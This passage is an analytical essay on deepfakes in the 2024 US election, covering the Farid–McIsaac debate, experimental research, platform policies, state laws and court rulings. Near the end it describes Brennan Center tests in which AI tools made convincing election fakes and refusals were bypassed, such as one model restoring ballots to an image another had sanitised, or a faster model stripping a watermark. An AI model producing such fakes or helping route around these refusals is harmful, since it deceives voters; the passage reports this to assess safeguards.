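Nobody can work out from these collections how many votes changed. The robocall that told people in one state not to vote counts as one item, and so does a picture of Harris in Soviet clothing that mostly entertained people who already disliked her. Engagement figures don't solve this. The deepfakes that Postiglione and colleagues recorded for 21 July averaged 79.9 million views, but a viewer may believe a video, laugh at it or share it to complain.

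The fact-checkers' percentages are also limited because they are shares of what fact-checkers chose to examine. As Axios explains, Meta's figure counts ratings by its partners, so it doesn't estimate how many Facebook posts were AI-generated. Neither figure covers private messages well, and even a very small share could include one fake that mattered. Zeve Sanderson of New York University told NPR that researchers still lacked a rigorous sense of who had used generative AI at scale, and for what.

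### McIsaac's case and Farid's "million cuts"

In August, McIsaac argued that the effect would be smaller than people feared. About 60% of states had held their primaries without serious disruption by AI. Election officials had rehearsed their responses, detection tools were improving, and polls found that Americans expected deceptive AI content, which he thought would make them harder to fool.

After the vote, he returned to the subject in the R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, which found no evidence of a meaningful effect on the results. One of its examples was Trump's post of fake images that seemed to show Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him. People quickly questioned the images, and Swift cited them when she endorsed Harris. Another example, a video that appeared to show an election worker destroying ballots in Pennsylvania, may not have been a deepfake.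 Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024) links false election videos from that state to a Russian network that filmed actors.

Other researchers mostly agreed with McIsaac about the result. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helps run the database of political deepfakes that Postiglione and colleagues used, told Tuquero that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. But he thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

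Farid replied to McIsaac that misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, had done its damage by slowly wearing away trust in government, the media and experts, not through "a single, major event". As evidence he cited false beliefs: 30% of Americans thought Trump had won the 2020 election, 22% had believed in late 2020 that Bill Gates planned to use vaccines to microchip people, and 15% denied that climate change was real.

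These figures support his view that many Americans believe false things, but we can learn little about deepfakes from them. Farid noted that all this had happened "without the full power of generative AI". To show that AI made matters worse, he would need to compare people who had seen deepfakes with similar people who hadn't, or show that trust fell faster once deepfakes became common.

McIsaac cited a seemingly contrary figure. The share of voters who said the election was run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024. He admitted that most of the rise came from Republicans, whose candidate had won this time, so the figure doesn't measure AI's effects either. But it does suggest that this kind of trust depends heavily on who wins and can recover quickly.

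Experiments test this more directly and partly support Farid. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain different versions of the Obama video with Jordan Peele's voice. The versions that hid the trick did not fool more people than the full video, which revealed it, but they left more people unsure whether Obama had really said the words. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The evidence for this link between uncertainty and lower trust is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw which version but not who felt unsure.

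A single fake can also harm its target. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) used a deepfake of a Dutch politician. People who saw it thought worse of him, though not of his party. Only 278 people took part, and a worse opinion of a politician straight after a video does not necessarily change a vote. The experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger suggested that simpler methods would have spread false beliefs just as well as deepfakes.

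The strongest evidence on the liar's dividend comes from Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then about a politician's response. Politicians kept more support by falsely calling the story misinformation than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media.

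So the dividend is real, at least for written reports, but the wider loss of trust that Farid described did not appear in these experiments. They were short, though, and he was talking about years of exposure. They also predate the best video generators, and video may become easier to deny as people learn what those generators can do.

Politicians did try the tactic. Besides his claim about the crowd at Harris's Detroit rally, Trump dismissed a genuine montage of his gaffes as AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported that he had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum, and he later lost heavily. According to Gizmodo's summary of the research, social media users were also more likely to mistake real images for AI than to mistake AI images for real ones. This finding fits Farid's account of a polluted information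 supply better than any count of deepfakes does.

By October 2026 Farid was making a much broader estimate, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* gives the figure in its summary of the interview, without a method. The figure depends on how the content was selected and on whether "fake" covers only deepfakes or also cheapfakes, automated accounts and false captions. It can't be compared with Meta's 1%, which is a share of debunked misinformation from two years earlier, and it doesn't show how many voters a deepfake deceived in 2024.

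## The rules Farid wanted for platforms, AI companies and campaigns

On 6 January 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove deepfake videos that met two conditions. First, the editing had to be hard for an average person to notice and likely to make people think the subject had said words they never said. Second, AI had to have merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the video looked authentic. Facebook exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to omit words or change their order (Owen, 2020).

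The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi met neither condition, since nobody had used AI to make it and the words were her own. Facebook's Monika Bickert confirmed at a House hearing on 8 January that the ban would not have removed it, according to Quartz. The chairwoman, Jan Schakowsky, had opened the hearing by calling the policy "wholly inadequate" for this reason (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Americans at Risk*, 2021).

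Farid called Facebook's deepfake policy "too narrowly construed". He told Quartz that low-tech videos like the Pelosi one were at least as misleading as a deepfake of a leader, and asked why Facebook didn't address "the broader issue of intentionally misleading videos". His laboratory had worked with the company on deepfakes, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook bans deepfakes, but new policy may not cover controversial Pelosi video* (2020).

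Facebook had other rules for cheapfakes. When fact-checkers rated a photo or video false, the company showed it to fewer people, attached warnings and refused to run it as an advertisement, according to the statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020). Henry Ajder of Deeptrace Labs, which studied deepfakes, thought it wise to write a rule before they became common. That is a good reason for a deepfake rule, but it doesn't explain why an equally misleading cheapfake should stay up.

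### Intent to mislead

Farid didn't draft an alternative, but his question suggests a rule based on whether someone meant to mislead, whatever software they used. Such a rule would be better than one based on technique, because a false impression does the same harm however the forger produced it, but it would also be much harder to apply.

The intent behind a trimmed clip is hard to judge. In 2024 Farid complained about videos that cropped or trimmed real footage to play up stereotypes about Biden's age. Facebook's 2020 exemption for omitted words would have covered some of the worst trimming, such as the Indian clip that dropped the word "not" from Rahul Gandhi's speech. But every news programme trims its footage too. An examiner with the original can show what is missing from a clip but not why the editor cut it. A platform would have to guess the motive from the caption and the account's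 history, or ask what an ordinary viewer would conclude, which tests the clip's effect rather than the editor's intent.

A clearly labeled AI-generated advertisement is an easier case, at least at first, because a campaign that says a scene is artificial is presumably not trying to mislead anyone about where it came from. But other people can copy the advertisement without the label.

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, combined the visuals of a real Kamala Harris advertisement with a cloned voice in which she called herself a "diversity hire". He labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk, who owns X and had endorsed Trump, shared it there with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, and X counted more than 123 million views of his post within days. People could see the parody label only if they clicked through to the original. A rule based on intent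 could exempt Kohls and still apply to Musk for sharing the same video, but only if someone could establish Musk's intent.

Farid was one of two experts who confirmed that AI had generated much of the audio. In *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024), he said the voice was very good and that, although most people wouldn't believe it was Harris's, the words were more powerful in her voice. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most people would think the video was real. Kohls said it was obviously parody with or without a label, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. None of them cited a survey of viewers. If Farid was right, the video could affect people without deceiving them, and a rule against intentionally misleading videos wouldn't address what worried him.

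Facebook's ban also left a gap for audio. The policy text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) refers to content that AI puts "onto a video", but the fake Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka was only speech over a still picture. Facebook would remove audio that broke its other standards, such as the one on voter suppression, but a candidate who seems to discuss rigging a vote isn't obviously discouraging anyone from voting. A rule about intent would close this gap. In his debate with McIsaac, Farid discussed the recording but not Facebook's rule.

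### What he asked of platforms

By the summer of 2020, Farid was putting less emphasis on removing content. In *Disinformation Online and a Country in Crisis* (2020), he told a House committee that the main problem was "algorithmic amplification". Platforms decide what to recommend, and their algorithms promote divisive and conspiratorial posts because these keep people engaged. He wanted companies to rank trusted information above untrusted and respectful content above hateful, and he suggested that advertisers could force the change by withholding their money.

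His best evidence came from YouTube. Over 20 months, his group collected more than 8 million of its recommendations, starting from videos on over 1,000 popular news and information channels. They used a classifier to estimate the share that led to conspiracy videos. It fell from April 2019 to a low of 3% in early June, then stayed between 3% and 5%. Farid concluded that YouTube could reduce such recommendations when it chose to. That seems fair, although the study was about conspiracy theories, not deepfakes, and didn't measure what viewers came to believe.

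Ranking suits hard cases better than removal because a platform can stop recommending a trimmed clip without proving anyone's motive, and the clip stays available. But the company still has to decide which information to trust, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had said he did not want to be "the arbiter of truth". Farid answered, correctly, that platforms already decide every day what billions of people see, but that doesn't mean they would choose well.

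He also wanted people to be able to sue platforms over harmful posts they leave up. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what users post. In a June 2020 interview with Futurism, Farid said Congress should keep the protection for taking posts down but change the protection for leaving harmful posts up. Platforms would then owe the public a reasonable duty of care, just as a carmaker can't excuse an exploding car by saying that cars are complicated. In *Additional Questions for the Record* (Farid, 2020), he told Congress that he wanted modest changes, not repeal.

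He didn't say what this duty would require when a suspected fake appears two days before an election, the case he feared most. Any lawsuit would come long after the vote, so liability could help only by making companies prepare for such fakes.

Farid said less about labels. He defended Twitter's freedom to put a warning on one of Trump's tweets, but this was not a call for platforms to label every deepfake.

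### What he asked of AI companies and campaigns

Farid wanted developers to think about misuse before releasing anything. He told Futurism that engineers should ask whether to build a tool at all and whether to make it so easy to download, and should build in safeguards. Commenting on the Harris video four years later, he said voice-cloning companies should do more to prevent harmful uses, but Swenson's story doesn't include any specific measures.

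He was more specific in a March 2023 article, which Route Fifty republished as *Watermarking ChatGPT, DALL-E and other generative AIs could help protect against fraud* (2023). Such a watermark is a hidden signal. Software can slightly change the colour of small clusters of pixels to form a sort of barcode that a machine can read and most people can't see, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies' New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn't Enough*. Sound can carry a similar signal. Text is the hardest to mark because, as Farid pointed out, it contains the least data. In his article, he raised the idea of watermarking the training data so that the system's output would also carry the mark.

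Farid wrote about provenance data in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, a post for the Content Authenticity Initiative, which paid him as an adviser. Passive forensics examines a finished file for traces, while active methods, such as provenance data and watermarks, add information when someone makes the file. Because active methods depend on cooperation, a forger can avoid them by using a generator that adds no watermark. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real.

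Farid asked very little of campaigns. In his 2020 testimony, the Futurism interview and the debate with McIsaac, he did not demand that they disclose AI-generated material or stop using it. He came closest in his written answers to Congress, where he supported Representative Anna Eshoo's bill to ban microtargeted political advertisements, which campaigns show only to narrowly selected groups. He argued that such targeting could be used to discourage marginalised communities from voting. He conceded that smaller campaigns might struggle to afford broader advertising, but said changes to advertising prices could fix that.

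This bill relates to one of Farid's fears from 2020, that a campaign might pay Facebook to show a fake to selected voters in a few states. It would have made such a fake harder to target, but it would have applied equally to truthful advertisements and would not have covered fakes that spread without payment.

### What governments did

The Biden robocall brought the fastest response. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. By December 2024, Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, as Tuquero reported. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. The ban targets a technique, an approach Farid had criticised, but this kind of rule works better for robocalls than for Facebook because few people have a good reason to phone thousands of strangers in a cloned voice.

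In August 2024, McIsaac counted 18 states with laws on deceptive AI in politics. By June 2026 there were 31, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 require disclosure, so a fabricated advertisement can usually keep running if it carries a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some election deepfakes even with a warning. Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules for AI in elections in September 2026.

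McIsaac argued in his last contribution to the debate that such laws restrict political speech and could violate the First Amendment. Even if courts allowed them, he argued, they would deepen public distrust and help the people who spread lies. He preferred voter education, practice for election officials and more public scepticism instead.

McIsaac's objection came in the debate's final turn, so Farid didn't reply to it there. In his 2020 testimony, he had argued that content moderation wasn't a free-speech issue because private companies may set rules for their own services. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook's rules violate the First Amendment, but it doesn't address McIsaac's objection, which was about laws.

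### What courts made of the laws

Federal judges have since agreed with much of McIsaac's constitutional argument. Kohls sued California in September 2024 over two new laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had cited the Harris video when he signed one of them, AB 2839, although legislators had introduced it months before the video existed (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024). AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who shared deceptive AI content about elections, but let satirists post deepfakes if they labelled them. Judge John Mendez suspended it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

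Mendez accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, according to The Washington Times (2025), but ruled that the state could not solve the problem through censorship. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he found the law was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that he also found it too vague, partly because California couldn't say whether the Harris video broke it.

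The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive content about candidates. Mendez struck it down because Section 230 overrode it, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Without a reform of Section 230 like the one Farid proposed, states will struggle to make platforms act. But that reform would not have saved AB 2839, and AB 2655 might still have failed on free-speech grounds, which its challengers also raised. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

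Rules that consider a person's state of mind have had mixed results. Hawaii's law covered people who recklessly distributed deceptive advertisements, and a federal judge held it unconstitutional in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows what it is and intends to hurt a candidate's reputation or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. This intent is different from an intent to mislead, because most people who mock a candidate just before an election hope to influence it.

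Minnesota's ban was still in force in February 2026. An appeals court had refused to suspend it, mainly because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The refusal was not a ruling that the ban complied with the First Amendment.

Disclosure rules are also vulnerable in court. Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, but in September 2026 a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order protected a former legislator and a political committee that wanted to use AI in that autumn's campaign. These rulings don't settle the law in other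 states, but they make it harder to assume that requiring labels is a legally safe compromise.

McIsaac's other claim, that such laws deepen distrust, is much weaker. He noted that trust in American institutions had been falling for decades, but that decline began long before these laws, and he offered no evidence that they had made it worse.

### What companies did voluntarily

Companies have more freedom than legislatures to restrict election fakes, and several did so in 2024. Meta, Facebook's parent company, required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and TikTok labelled some AI content automatically. OpenAI blocked images of real people and banned political campaigns from using its tools. Meta and OpenAI said their systems had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. But PolitiFact found that Meta's system readily made images that could support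 the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

Tests in 2026 by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, suggest that these safeguards are still unreliable. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six chatbots declined to endorse false election claims in text, even under pressure. But every tool asked for fake images, video or audio produced something convincing. The fakes included one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

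Some refusals were easy to get around. A tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake memo, but a faster version removed it.

When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT had improved and was producing cartoons instead of realistic fakes. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's chatbot made a fake executive order on postal voting it had refused to make in April. Companies can evidently strengthen or drop these protections quickly, even weeks before an election. This supports Farid's view that companies need outside pressure. However, Ahmed gives no success rates, and the tests don't show how many people ask for such fakes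 or whether any voter believes them.

California now requires AI companies to attach provenance data to generated images and to offer free detection tools, much like the measures Farid promoted. After the law took effect, the researchers again asked chatbots whether AI-generated images were real, and the chatbots still failed to spot them. The images may have carried provenance data that the chatbots didn't check, in which case the data wouldn't help a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture.
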